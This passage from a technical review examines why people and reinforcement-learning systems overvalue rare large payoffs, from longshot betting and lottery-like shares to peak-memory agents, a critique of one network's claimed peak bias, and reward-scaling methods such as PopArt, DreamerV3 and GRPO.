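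Snowberg and Wolfers therefore took the curves that fitted the simple bets and used them to predict the odds on more complicated ones. In an exacta, the bettor has to name the first two horses in the right order. Let $O_A$ be the odds on horse A winning, $O_{B|A}$ the odds on B coming second if A wins, and $E$ the odds on the exacta. If bettors misjudge the chance of each step separately, the odds should satisfy

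$$E + 1 = (O_A + 1)(O_{B|A} + 1).$$

If they judge the chances correctly and like risk, the odds should instead satisfy

$$U(E) = U(O_A)\,U(O_{B|A}),$$

where $U$ is the utility of winning at the given odds, on a scale where losing is worth 0 and not betting is worth 1.

Suppose A is at 4 to 1 and B is at 9 to 1. Taken at face value, these odds give A a one-fifth chance of winning and B a one-tenth chance. If A wins, B's chance of finishing second is one tenth divided by the remaining four fifths, which is one eighth, or 7 to 1. The first formula then gives $5 \times 8 - 1 = 39$, or 39 to 1, for A followed by B. The same calculation gives 44 to 1 for B followed by A. The average odds in the data were also 39 to 1 and 44 to 1. The risk-loving model predicts shorter odds, because people who enjoy risk should accept a worse deal on a bet this risky.

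Across all the races, the misjudgement model came closer than the risk-loving model to the actual price for 58% of exactas and 71% of trifectas, where the bettor must name the first three horses in order. Neither model was accurate. The misjudgement model's average error was 28% for exactas and 57% for trifectas, compared with 34% and 100% for the risk-loving model.

The test works only if people think about an exacta one step at a time. If they instead misjudge the chance of the whole combination, the two models make the same predictions. Snowberg and Wolfers also acknowledge that the curve of "perceived" probabilities could describe a taste for certain kinds of gamble. Their results count against any theory in which a bet's appeal depends only on its overall odds, including the idea that people back outsiders for the bragging rights. But a bettor whose choices fit the better model may still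 know a horse's chances accurately and give them too much weight.

### Cheap contracts on prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay 1 dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so the price can serve as a rough estimate of the event's probability. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied the US market Kalshi from 2021 to April 2025. Contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of the purchase price on average, while those above 50 cents made a small profit. Small errors in price can cause large percentage losses on cheap contracts. For example, a 5-cent contract that pays out 3% of the time loses 40% on average, although it is overpriced by only 2 cents.

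The evidence from Polymarket, another large prediction market, is less clear. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million trades and found that purchases below 10 cents lost 19% of the money spent, with a 95% confidence interval from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. The result is a 6% loss if every contract counts equally, and a 4% gain if related contracts are grouped into events and every event counts equally. People spent most on longshots in the events where longshots did worst.

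The bias was clear in politics and cryptocurrency but absent in sports, which is odd if people generally overestimate small chances. Prices were also least accurate in the middle of the range. Contracts priced at 35 to 40 cents paid out about 6 percentage points less often than their prices implied, while the errors below 10 cents were at most about half a point. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe take this as evidence that misjudged probabilities don't explain the losses at the extremes. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the average longshot cost just over 1 cent and could not have been overpriced by 6 cents.

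Unlike lottery players, people who often trade these contracts see many longshots win or lose. Experience seems to help them only somewhat. The most experienced fifth of Polymarket accounts lost about 22% on cheap contracts, compared with 38% for the least experienced fifth. (These figures assume that buyers held their contracts to the end, but many sold earlier.) Accounts that had favored longshots unusually strongly in the past did about as badly on them as everyone else, so the losses don't come mainly from a small group of habitual gamblers.

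Disagreement among traders could cause part of the bias even if no one is drawn to extreme payoffs. The people who buy a 5-cent contract mostly think its chances are better than 5%, even if most other people think they are worse. A model by Bürgi and colleagues reproduces the returns on Kalshi by combining moderate disagreement with a slight tendency to overestimate small chances. An overpriced longshot therefore doesn't show that the typical trader overestimates its chances by the same amount.

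### Shares that recently had one very good day

Nobody publishes the odds that a share will soar, so investors who want a jackpot have to look for clues, and a recent large gain is an obvious one. *Maxing out* (Bali, Cakici and Whitelaw, 2011) tested whether investors overpay for shares with such a gain. For each month from 1962 to 2005, the study sorted US shares into ten groups by their largest one-day return that month, which it called MAX, and measured what each group earned over the next month.

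MAX can be high even when the total return is modest. A share that rises 0.5% on each of 20 trading days gains 10.5% over the month and has a MAX of 0.5%. A share that jumps 15% on one day and loses 0.3% on each of the other 19 gains only 8.6%, but its MAX is 15%.

The lowest group went on to earn about 1 percentage point a month more than the highest. When larger companies counted for more, the bottom seven groups all earned around 1% a month, and the top group earned roughly nothing. The MAX effect therefore comes mainly from a minority of shares with very large jumps. It remained after Bali and colleagues allowed for company size and for the tendency of shares that have just risen to fall back. Later studies found it in other countries, including European markets (Walkshäusl, 2014) and Australia (Zhong and Gray, 2016).

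It is harder to establish whether buyers want a jackpot. Shares with a large best day usually have large falls too, and earlier research had found that volatile shares tend to earn low returns. In the US data, controlling for MAX reversed that relationship, which suggests that investors dislike volatility but overpay for the chance of a big gain. But MAX and volatility are so closely related that their effects are hard to separate. Hou and Loh (2016), in *Have We Solved the Idiosyncratic Volatility Puzzle?*, compared many proposed explanations for the low returns on volatile shares. A preference for lottery-like payoffs was among the more promising, but all the explanations together accounted for only 29% to 54% of the puzzle in individual shares.

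Limits on short selling help to explain why the overpricing lasts. A trader who thinks a share is too expensive can borrow it and sell it, which pushes the price down, and hope to buy it back for less. This is costly and risky for shares in small, volatile companies, which include many high-MAX shares. Zhong and Gray found that the effect was concentrated in shares that already looked overpriced by other measures and reversed in shares that looked underpriced. If investors were generally willing to pay extra for jackpots, returns should have been lower in both groups. But a shortage of short sellers cannot explain why anyone wanted to buy the overpriced shares.

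Investors who buy shares after a sharp rise may simply have noticed them. Barber and Odean (2008) showed in *All That Glitters* that individual investors tend to buy shares that catch their attention, including those whose price has just moved sharply in either direction. If attention were the whole explanation, a 15% fall should attract buyers about as much as a 15% rise, even though a fall does not resemble a lottery win.

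Past losses seem to matter as well. An, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Lottery-Related Anomalies*, found that lottery-like shares did badly mainly when their holders had lost money on them. When the holders were in profit, this underperformance was weak or reversed. The pattern makes more sense if investors who have lost money want one big win to get it back. If investors always gave rare gains the same extra weight, their past profits or losses should make no difference.

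### Paying for the chance to hope

Someone who pays $2 for a lottery ticket that returns 60 cents on average may think the jackpot is more likely than it is, or may know the odds and give the prize too much weight. They may also get $1.40 worth of pleasure from imagining what they would do with the money, in which case they lose nothing by their own standards. The lottery's sales records look the same whichever of these is true.

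Lockwood and colleagues therefore surveyed about 2,900 Americans. The average respondent thought that lotteries pay out only 29% of stakes, less than half the true figure, so overestimating the overall payout doesn't explain why people buy tickets, though they could still overestimate the chance of the jackpot. People who made more mistakes in questions about probability and finance spent more on tickets, and so did people who said they played too much. The survey answers explained 16% of the differences in spending, and 36% once the analysis included questions about risk, whether playing seemed fun and whether people enjoyed thinking about winning.

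The economists estimate from these answers that Americans would spend 43% less on lotteries without these biases, and they attribute the remaining spending to motives such as entertainment and anticipation. The estimate relies on correlations, and people who play a lot for other reasons may also answer the questions differently. The economists also count poor self-control as a bias, although someone can buy too many tickets without overrating the jackpot.

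Scratch cards, which give the result at once, made up 65% of US lottery sales in 2019, while Mega Millions and Powerball together made up 9%. This suggests that people don't buy lottery tickets mainly for the chance to hope, because they would then prefer tickets that give them a few days to hope. But scratch cards also pay back a larger share of the stakes, and some people may enjoy the scratching, so hope could still be the reason people buy tickets for the big jackpots.

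## Simulated agents that value a peak above a larger total

A simulated agent's preferences are easier to explain than a lottery player's, because the programmer sets the agent's goal and can look up its estimate of every option. In simulations, an agent that stores only the best payoff from each option can come to prefer a peak to a larger total. A neural network trained on sequences of rewards has also overrated the path with the peak, but the reason is much less certain.

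### Why a running average does not favour peaks

The simplest learner keeps a running average of what each option has paid. After the $n$th reward from an option, $r_n$, it changes its estimate $Q$ by

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \frac{1}{n}\,(r_n - Q).$$

The result is exactly the mean of the rewards so far, so a large reward affects it only in proportion to its size. For the gamble with a 10% chance of 270 points, the estimate settles at 27, so the learner comes to prefer a sure 36 points.

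Many programs replace $1/n$ with a fixed step such as 0.1, so that their estimates adjust if the payoffs change. A jackpot then has a temporary effect. If the estimate is 27 when the 270 arrives, it jumps to 51 and then falls with each zero, to 46, 42, 37 and 34. The gamble's estimate therefore stays above the sure 36 for four choices in a row. But during long runs of zeros the estimate drops below 27, and over time the errors cancel out.

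A learner that sees only the payoffs of the options it picks can make lasting errors, but it usually undervalues the gamble rather than overvaluing it. Suppose it tries each option once and then always picks the one with the higher average. Nine times in ten, the gamble pays nothing on the first try and the learner never picks it again, even if the alternative is a sure 18, which is worse than the gamble. If the gamble pays 270 on the first try, the learner keeps picking it and updating its estimate. When the alternative is a sure 36, seven zeros in a row then bring the gamble's average below 36, and the learner switches. Averaging can therefore reproduce the neglect of rare jackpots that psychologists find in people, but a lasting attraction to peaks needs a different rule.

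### An agent that stores only the best payoff

Mitsokapas and Harris (2021), in *Decision-making with distorted memory*, study an agent that keeps nothing about an option except the largest payoff it has ever given. They took the idea from the peak-end rule and left out the end. The agent chooses again and again between two options, A and B. If $M_A$ and $M_B$ are the records so far, both starting at 0, it picks A with probability

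$$P(A) = \frac{e^{M_A/T}}{e^{M_A/T} + e^{M_B/T}}.$$

$T$ measures the noise in the decision. When $T$ is large, the agent picks almost at random, and when $T$ is small, it nearly always picks the option with the higher record.

In the main example, rewards follow an exponential distribution, so the larger a reward is, the rarer it is. Option A gives an average of half a point and option B an average of one point, so an agent trying to maximize its total should always pick B.

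A record can rise but never fall, which creates a reinforcing loop. Suppose the agent has picked A 100 times and B once. The best of 100 payoffs from A is about 2.6 on average, while a single payoff from B averages 1. Seven tries of B would typically produce a record as high as A's, but the agent is unlikely to make them. At a noise level of 0.25, the probability that it picks B next is only about 0.2%, and each further pick of A could raise A's record.

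Whether the agent escapes depends on how fast its chance of picking B shrinks. Mitsokapas and Harris simplify the model by replacing each record with its typical size, which after $n$ tries is the option's average payoff times the natural logarithm of $n$. In this simplified model, an agent that has picked A $t$ times in a row and never tried B picks B next with probability roughly $t^{-0.5/T}$.

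At $T = 0.25$ the probability of switching is $1/t^2$. After 100 picks of A, the chances of switching on all later choices add up to about 1%, so the agent will almost certainly stay with the worse option forever. At $T = 0.5$ the probability is $1/t$, which adds up to infinity over an endless run of choices, so the agent will eventually try B. At this noise level, one try is often enough to start the loop working in B's favour. The critical amount of noise equals the average payoff of the worse option.

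To check this, Mitsokapas and Harris simulated 100,000 agents for up to a million choices each. With almost no noise, the agents repeated whatever they had picked first, so half ended up with each option and the average payoff was 0.75. As the noise rose towards 0.5, more agents switched away from A, and in long runs the average payoff approached its maximum of 1. Noisier agents also come to prefer B, but slowly. At $T = 2$, the formula for the simplified model implies that about 10% of choices still go to A after a thousand choices, and 1% after a million.

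Some of this has little to do with peaks, because with almost no noise, an agent that kept running averages would also repeat its first choice. Any positive average is higher than the other option's starting value of zero. At moderate noise the two agents differ. An averaging agent at $T = 0.25$ that has tried only A picks B about 12% of the time, however long it has been picking A, so it soon learns that B is better.

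Averaging is not always better. At $T = 0.5$, an agent that has learned both averages picks B only 73% of the time and never improves. The agent that stores records eventually picks B almost always, because the gap between the two records keeps growing.

In this example the better option also has the larger extremes, so the records mislead the agent only when it has tried A far more often than B. The problem is worse when the option with the lower average has the higher peak, as with the earlier choice between a sure 36 and a 10% chance of 270. Once the agent has won the gamble and tried the sure payment, its records stay at 270 for the gamble and 36 for the sure payment. From then on it takes the gamble more than half the time at every noise level (91% of the time at $T = 100$) and loses 9 points on average each time it does. More noise can't correct this, because at most it makes the agent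 choose at random.

### How the size of the record depends on the tail

The shape of the payoff distribution determines how the records grow. In *Random walkers with extreme value memory*, Harris (2015) worked this out for two identical options, such as two equally good routes to work, and extended it to unequal options in the later paper with Mitsokapas.

| Payoffs | Typical record after $n$ tries | Two identical options in the long run | Most profitable noise when one option is better |
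|---|---|---|---|
| Capped, such as any number from 0 to 1 | Approaches the cap | The agent picks each about half the time | Moves towards zero as time passes |
| Exponential | Grows with the logarithm of $n$ | The agent settles on one if there is little noise, and keeps picking both if there is more | Stays near the worse option's average |
| Heavy tail | Grows as a power of $n$ | The agent settles on one, whatever the noise | Keeps rising as time passes |

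When rewards are capped, the records of both options approach their caps, and a little noise is then enough to outweigh the remaining difference between identical options. The agent therefore avoids the trap, but it can also stop distinguishing options by how often they give a reward. Suppose A gives 10 points one time in ten, B gives 10 points nine times in ten, and both otherwise give nothing. Both records soon reach 10, and the agent picks each option half the time. It averages 5 points per choice, whereas always choosing B would average 9.

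Heavy tails have the opposite effect. A single enormous payoff can put one record far ahead, and the typical gap keeps widening as the agent repeats its choice, so any fixed amount of noise can delay the trap but eventually becomes too small to prevent it. In one of Harris's examples, where the payoffs average 1 and their tail falls off as the square of their size, an even split between the options becomes unstable after about 32 choices at a noise level of $T = 1$ and after about 3,200 at $T = 10$.

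Payoffs that follow a bell curve are closer to the exponential case. Their records grow even more slowly, so identical options eventually get equal shares. But if there is little noise, the agent can still get stuck over any realistic number of choices.

Harris also added the "end" back in by letting the agent average the record with the latest payoff from each option. This has much the same effect as doubling the noise, because the record counts for only half as much and the latest payoffs favour neither option in the long run. Harris suggests that the findings could matter for questionnaires that ask people to reflect on past choices, since some rating scales are capped, such as 0 to 10, and others are open-ended.

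Neither paper compares the model with people's actual choices, and a model based purely on peak memory would describe those choices badly. The students in Mason and colleagues' experiment repeatedly saw an option with a 10% chance of 40 points pay out, and still turned it down about three times out of four. An agent that stored only the best payoff would have chosen that option nearly every time, unless its choices were very noisy.

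### Storing the best total instead of the best reward

A working game-playing program has used a similar memory. In *Model-Free Episodic Control*, Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016) gave an agent a table with an entry for each action in each situation. The entry holds the highest return that the agent has ever obtained after taking that action, and the agent picks the action with the highest entry:

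$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \max\{Q(s,a),\, R\}.$$

Here $R$ is the discounted total from that point to the end of the game, so the agent remembers its best total rather than its best single reward. After walking each of the two ten-step paths once, it would store 16.05 for the steady path and 12.81 for the peak path, and would correctly prefer the steady one.

The memory fails when rewards depend on chance. If a gamble once yields 270, its entry stays at 270 however often it later yields nothing. Blundell and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is unsuited to random environments, where it would make the agent strongly risk-seeking. They designed it for settings where the same action nearly always leads to the same result. In five Atari games without such randomness, the agent learned faster at first than the standard methods of the time, though some of those later overtook it in two games. Storing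 the latest return instead of the highest did worse in early tests, so keeping the highest helps when results are predictable.

Other researchers have since added randomness. *Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls* (2021) describes tests with noisy rewards, rewards whose sign was sometimes reversed, or actions that often appeared to do nothing. On Cart Pole, an easy task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the best-return agent learned quickly but was too optimistic to solve the noisy versions. *Is prioritized sweeping the better episodic control?* (2017) reports the same pattern in random environments more generally, where methods that do not average properly can start well but soon fall behind.

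### Temporal-difference errors and eligibility traces

The network that Veselý and colleagues trained overestimated the value of the peak path, even though it doesn't store maxima. The way such a network learns may explain the error.

The network gives each step $s_t$ a value $V(s_t)$, its estimate of the discounted rewards still to come. After the next reward arrives, it compares that estimate with the reward plus the discounted value of the step that follows. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

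$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Suppose all the estimates are 0 on the first walk down the peak path. The first two errors are 0, and the third is 10. Training on the errors one step at a time would raise only the estimate just before the 10. The estimate one step earlier would rise on the second walk, and the estimate at the start of the path would rise on the third.

An eligibility trace speeds this up by keeping a fading record of the steps just visited, so that one error can correct several estimates at once. In a network the trace, $z$, adds up the gradients, which describe how each adjustable weight affects the estimates:

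$$z_t = \gamma\lambda z_{t-1} + \nabla V(s_t), \qquad \Delta\theta = \alpha\,\delta_t\, z_t.$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the trace fades. With $\lambda = 0.3$ and a discount factor of 0.95, the previous step gets 28.5% of a full correction, and the one before that gets about 8%.

A learner with a separate table entry for every step does not need long traces. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (2018) describes them as a convenient way to speed up learning in such a table. With enough walks and suitable step sizes, the table reaches the same correct values at every setting of $\lambda$. A neural network is less predictable because many steps share the same weights, so correcting one estimate changes others.

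### How the network came to overrate the peak path

Veselý and colleagues trained a network with a single hidden layer of 16 units for 1,000 episodes, each equally likely to use either of the two paths. The learning rate was 0.01 and the discount factor was 0.95, which makes the correct values 16.05 and 12.81. The network made no choices during training, so its "preference" for a path is just a higher value estimate.

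They repeated the training at different settings of $\lambda$. Between about 0.15 and 0.50, the estimate was higher for the peak path than for the steady one. Outside that range the order was correct. They call the error Trace-Mediated Peak Bias.

These results came from stochastic gradient descent, which changes each weight by a fixed multiple of its gradient. The reversal disappeared with RMSprop, which divides each weight's change by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients.

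Their explanation is that the reward of 10 causes a "gradient shock". A large reward produces a large error, the trace spreads that error back over earlier steps, and the resulting change to the shared weights disturbs estimates throughout the network. They argue that one such change can outweigh the combined effect of many small rewards. RMSprop would prevent this by shrinking unusually large changes.

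In *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) point out that a fixed learning rate can change a network's output far too much on one step and far too little on the next, especially when the network learns from one experience at a time. They instead decide how much the estimate should change and calculate the learning rate from that, combining this with traces and RMSprop-style scaling. They describe a general instability and do not report that it favours paths with a peak.

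The shock account also fits poorly with the range of $\lambda$ in which the reversal occurs. A longer trace should make the shock worse. By the time the 10 arrives, the trace contains three gradients. If these point the same way, the trace is about 1.4 times as large as a single gradient at $\lambda = 0.3$ and about 2.9 times as large at $\lambda = 1$. If the account is right, the bias should therefore be strongest near $\lambda = 1$, where Veselý and colleagues found none.

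### A shorter horizon would produce the same reversal

The formula that Veselý and colleagues print for the training loss suggests a simpler explanation, which their paper does not consider. The loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and theirs is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=0}^{9} \lambda^t\, \delta_t^2.$$

Each error counts for less the further it is from the start of the path. At $\lambda = 0.3$ the first error has a weight of 1, the third has 0.09, and the tenth has about 0.00002. The network therefore gets almost no training on the last steps.

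They present this formula as equivalent to an eligibility trace, but it isn't the standard equivalent. The standard method trains every step towards a target called the λ-return:

$$G^\lambda_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \lambda^{n-1}\, G_{t:t+n}.$$

Each $G_{t:t+n}$ is the sum of the next $n$ rewards and the network's estimate of what follows, with later rewards discounted. If the path ends within those $n$ steps, it is the actual total. In the standard method, $\lambda$ controls how far ahead the target extends from each step, and the last step gets as much training as the first. At $\lambda = 1$, the standard target is the actual total of the remaining rewards, whereas the printed loss only gives ten one-step errors equal weight.

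If the late steps go untrained, their estimates stay near their starting values, which are presumably close to zero, and the rewards there never reach the estimate at the start. The network then values each path by its first few rewards. This alone can reverse the order:

| Rewards counted from the start | Steady path | Peak path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 9.0 |
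| 5 | 9.05 | 9.03 |
| All 10 | 16.05 | 12.81 |

The peak path is ahead only when the horizon is three or four steps long. A shorter horizon excludes the reward of 10, and a longer one lets the steady rewards catch up. So as $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 and the horizon lengthens, the steady path should lead at first, then the peak path, then the steady path again. Veselý and colleagues found this pattern.

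A rough calculation also gives the edges of the range. It replaces the network with a lookup table, which has no shared weights and so can't spread a shock from one step to another. It assumes 500 walks down each path, with each visit to the first step closing 8% of the gap between the estimate and its target. Under the printed loss at $\lambda = 0.3$, each visit closes 2.4% of the gap at the second step, 0.7% at the third, and 0.2% at the fourth. The final estimates are about 6.5 for the steady path and about 8.6 for the peak path. When the calculation is repeated at other values of $\lambda$, the peak path is ahead from $\lambda \approx 0.16$ to $\lambda \approx 0.49$, almost exactly the range in the paper.

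The match is suggestive, but it isn't proof. The 8% is a guess chosen to make the numbers fit, and a smaller figure would move the whole range upwards. A learning rate of 0.01 gives a step of 2% in a lookup table, but in a network the step also depends on the size of the gradients, which changes during training. Still, adjusting a single number reproduces both ends of the range without traces, shared weights or oversized updates.

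The printed loss also weakens the shock that is supposed to cause the bias. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the error of 10 is weighted by 0.09, so at the start of training it pushes on the parameters with a strength of 0.9. The first reward on the steady path is only 2, but its error has full weight and pushes with a strength of 2. The peak pushes harder only when $\lambda$ is above about 0.45, near the top of the range where the reversal occurs.

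A shortened horizon would also explain why the reversal disappears under RMSprop. In a lookup table, the entry for the tenth step always receives tiny gradients. RMSprop divides them by their typical size, so the late steps learn about as fast as the early ones. In a network, this correction is only partial because the same weights serve several steps. RMSprop may therefore have removed the bias by training the late steps properly rather than by dampening shocks.

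All of this assumes that Veselý and colleagues used the loss they printed. If their program used the standard λ-return and the formula is a misprint, the shortened horizon can't explain their result. They do not appear to have released code or a longer version of the paper, and no published reply seems to have appeared by December 2026.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A few small experiments would be enough to tell the two explanations apart.

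| Experiment | If gradient shocks are the cause | If the horizon is too short |
|---|---|---|
| Read off the estimate for the peak path | Above 12.81 | About 9 at most |
| Move the 10 from step three to step eight | The reversal remains | The reversal disappears |
| Train with the standard λ-return | The reversal remains | The reversal disappears |
| Use a lookup table with the printed loss | The reversal disappears | The reversal remains |

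The size of the estimate is the easiest to check. Veselý and colleagues describe the error as an overestimate of the peak path. Leaving out rewards can only lower an estimate that starts near zero, so it could not explain a value clearly above 12.81. A value around 9 would mean the network had underestimated both paths, the steady one by more.

Moving the peak is informative because, under the shock account, traces amplify distant errors, so a later peak should do at least as much harm. With a horizon of three or four steps, a reward of 10 at step eight would hardly affect the network's estimate for the peak path. That estimate would drop to almost nothing, although the correct value would fall only to 10.76.

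Longer training would also help, because if the late steps are merely slow to learn, the reversal at a given $\lambda$ should eventually disappear. This might take a long time, because in the lookup-table calculation at $\lambda = 0.3$, the tenth step would need around 600,000 visits to close most of its gap.

Researchers could also measure the shocks directly by logging the gradients during training and checking whether any are large enough to make an update overshoot its target. With a learning rate of 0.01, an update on the first step overshoots only if the squared length of the gradient exceeds 50. For the step with the 10, the printed loss at $\lambda = 0.3$ raises that threshold to more than 500.

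### Whether this explains human memory

Veselý and colleagues conclude from their experiment that the peak-end rule emerges in any system that combines distributed representations (knowledge spread over many shared weights) with trace-like learning and doesn't normalise its updates. They also say that adaptive optimisers such as RMSprop are necessary for estimating values rationally.

Their own results contradict both claims as stated. When $\lambda$ was below 0.15 or above 0.50, the same network ranked the paths correctly with the same fixed learning rate and no normalisation. A lookup table can also learn the right values with plain fixed steps. At most, the experiment shows that the bias can occur in one small network, at some settings, with one pair of paths.

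The comparison with people is even weaker, because the paper includes no human data and does not test the effect of changing how a path ends. Removing the final 6 from the peak path would lower its peak-end score from 8 to 5, but would not change the estimate of a network with a short horizon. If the estimate did fall, the peak-end rule might not be the reason, because the correct value would also fall, from 12.81 to about 9.

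There is some evidence that people learn with something like eligibility traces. *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making* (2017) fitted learning models to people's choices and found that models with traces did significantly better than the same models without them. But those models keep a separate entry for each combination of situation and action, so they work without the shared weights that the shock account depends on. The result therefore doesn't show that traces distort people's memories.

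The timing is also wrong. The students who held their hands in cold water judged each trial after experiencing it once, while the network needed hundreds of walks down each path to form its estimates. The monkeys that came to prefer a sequence with a large squirt of juice did so after a four-second pause without reward, and such a pause adds no new reward errors for a trace to spread.

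## How training algorithms handle unusually large rewards

Large rewards cause oversized updates, a problem that designers of learning programs have had to deal with for years. Veselý and colleagues blame such updates for their network's preference for the peak path, though that explanation is doubtful in their case. Some remedies for oversized updates cause a program to give large rewards too little weight, while a few recent methods are designed to favour them.

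### Why one large reward can take over an update

A program that learns a policy directly tries an answer, works out which change to its weights would make that answer more likely, and multiplies the change by the reward. The average of these changes is the policy gradient, which Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$g = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\right].$$

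Here $x$ is an answer, $R(x)$ is its reward, and $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives it. An answer contributes ten times as much to the training update with a reward of 10 as it would with a reward of 1.

On average this is correct. Suppose a program faces the earlier choice between a sure 36 points and a 10% chance of 270, and picks each option half the time. Ten gambles typically include one win, so together they push the program toward gambling with a strength of 270, while ten sure rewards push it toward the sure option with a strength of 360. In the long run, the program learns to prefer the sure option.

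A single update can still move the policy far toward the worse option. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number $\theta$ and gambles with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and the learning rate is 0.01. Starting from 50%, one win raises the probability of gambling to 79%, while one sure payment lowers it only to 46%. After a win, the program therefore gambles on most of its next tries and learns less about the sure payment, which is the better option.

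This problem gets worse as the answer gets rarer. Suppose an answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing and the program learns from batches of 16 answers. About 98% of batches don't contain it. Under Kim and Barke's formula, a batch that does contain it gives it 62.5 times its average contribution. The contribution is correct when averaged over many batches, but far from that average in any single batch.

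### Clipping, rescaling and compressing

In 2015, researchers at DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned to play dozens of Atari video games. Rewards in these games range from single points to thousands. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), DQN limited every reward to between −1 and +1 so that one learning rate would work for all the games. As a result, the program could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones.

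Clipping rewards at 1 can produce the opposite of an outlier-driven preference. A single reward of 100 is worth five times as much as ten rewards of 2, but after clipping it counts as 1 and the ten small rewards count as 10. On the ten-step paths, the steady path leads 20 to 16 before clipping and 10 to 2 after. DQN still played well with clipped rewards. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) suggests that many Atari games happen to suit a player who collects as many rewards as possible, whatever their size.

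*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) presents an alternative called PopArt. It shifts and rescales the totals the network learns to predict so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Whenever the shift or scale changes, PopArt also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions stay the same when converted back to points. For example, an output of 0.5 stands for 12 points if the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 4. If both later become 20, PopArt changes the output to −0.4, which still stands for 12 points.

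This kind of rescaling keeps the order of the options, so a reward of 100 still outweighs ten rewards of 2. In the game Time Pilot, the PopArt agent learned to go quickly for a mothership worth many points. PopArt also made the size of updates more even across games. In a later version of DQN, the typical gradient size varied across games by a factor of more than a million without clipping, nearly 10,000 with clipping, and less than 100 with PopArt.

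PopArt can improve scores greatly. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained one agent on 57 Atari games with unclipped rewards. Its median score was 101% of human performance with PopArt and close to 0% without it. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), a standard agent scored 0.993 on a simple game called Catch, but only 0.002 when the experimenters multiplied every reward by 1,000. With PopArt, it scored 0.996 on the multiplied rewards. PopArt didn't help when they divided the rewards by 1,000.

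DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, compresses large numbers with the formula $\text{sign}(x)\ln(1+|x|)$, which turns 100 into 4.6 and 2 into 1.1. But compression can distort an average. If a network learned the average compressed payoff of the 10% chance of 270 and then undid the compression, it would value the gamble at less than 1 point. DreamerV3 avoids this by estimating the probability of each of a series of widely spaced values and then using those probabilities to average the values in ordinary points, which keeps the gamble's value at 27.

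When DreamerV3 updates its policy, it also divides the totals by the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles (or by 1, if that distance is smaller). Suppose 99 of 100 totals are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and the last is 1,000. The divisor is about 9, so the outlier barely affects how the other totals are scaled, but the outlier is still about 111 after the division. RMSprop, which removed the reversal in Veselý and colleagues' network, rescales the gradients instead of the rewards.

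### One wrong score in a group of eight

Many developers of language models use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from 2024. The model answers the same question several times, and training compares the answers with each other. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the advantage of answer $i$ as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

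where $\mu$ is the mean score of the group and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. The advantage replaces the reward in the policy gradient, so training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The advantages in a group add up to zero. As *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, raising one answer's advantage therefore lowers others.

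Suppose seven answers score 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.8. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.2. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the best answer an advantage of +1.5 and the worst −1.5. If an eighth answer scores 10 because of a scoring error, the mean rises to 1.69 and the standard deviation to 3.15. The eighth answer gets an advantage of +2.64, and the 0.8 answer falls from +1.5 to −0.28, so training makes the best of the original seven answers less likely. The difference in advantage between the best and worst of those seven shrinks from 3.0 to 0.19.

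No advantage in a group of $G$ answers can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for a group of eight. A score of 10 already brings the advantage within 0.2% of that limit, so a score of 1,000 would do hardly any more damage. But a tiny difference can also reach the limit. If seven answers score 0.50 and the eighth scores 0.51, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes this problem in a system that recommends items. A list with an item that one person in 40 had named could get the same advantage as a list with an item that all 40 had named. One training run without a length control broke down, but another with it did not.

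Some developers leave out the division. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, did so because dividing amplifies noise in finely graded scores. Without the division, the wrong score in the example has an advantage of 8.31, while the best answer in the ordinary group of seven has 0.3, so one error can outweigh many other groups in the same batch.

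He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, ran into both problems. They wanted a model to answer only if its chance of being right exceeded a target $p$ stated in the prompt. A correct answer earned 1, declining to answer earned 0, and a wrong answer earned $-p/(1-p)$, which is −1 at a target of 50% and −9 at 90%. Most groups contained only one or two different scores. With two, GRPO's advantages depend only on how many answers got each score, so a penalty of 9 had the same effect as a penalty of 1 and the model ignored the target.

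Removing the division made the penalties affect training, but the largest ones could then dominate it. The researchers therefore scaled down all rewards at high targets, increasingly so as training went on. Their model declined about 19% of questions at a target of 10% and about 49% at a target of 90%.

### What the robust versions achieve

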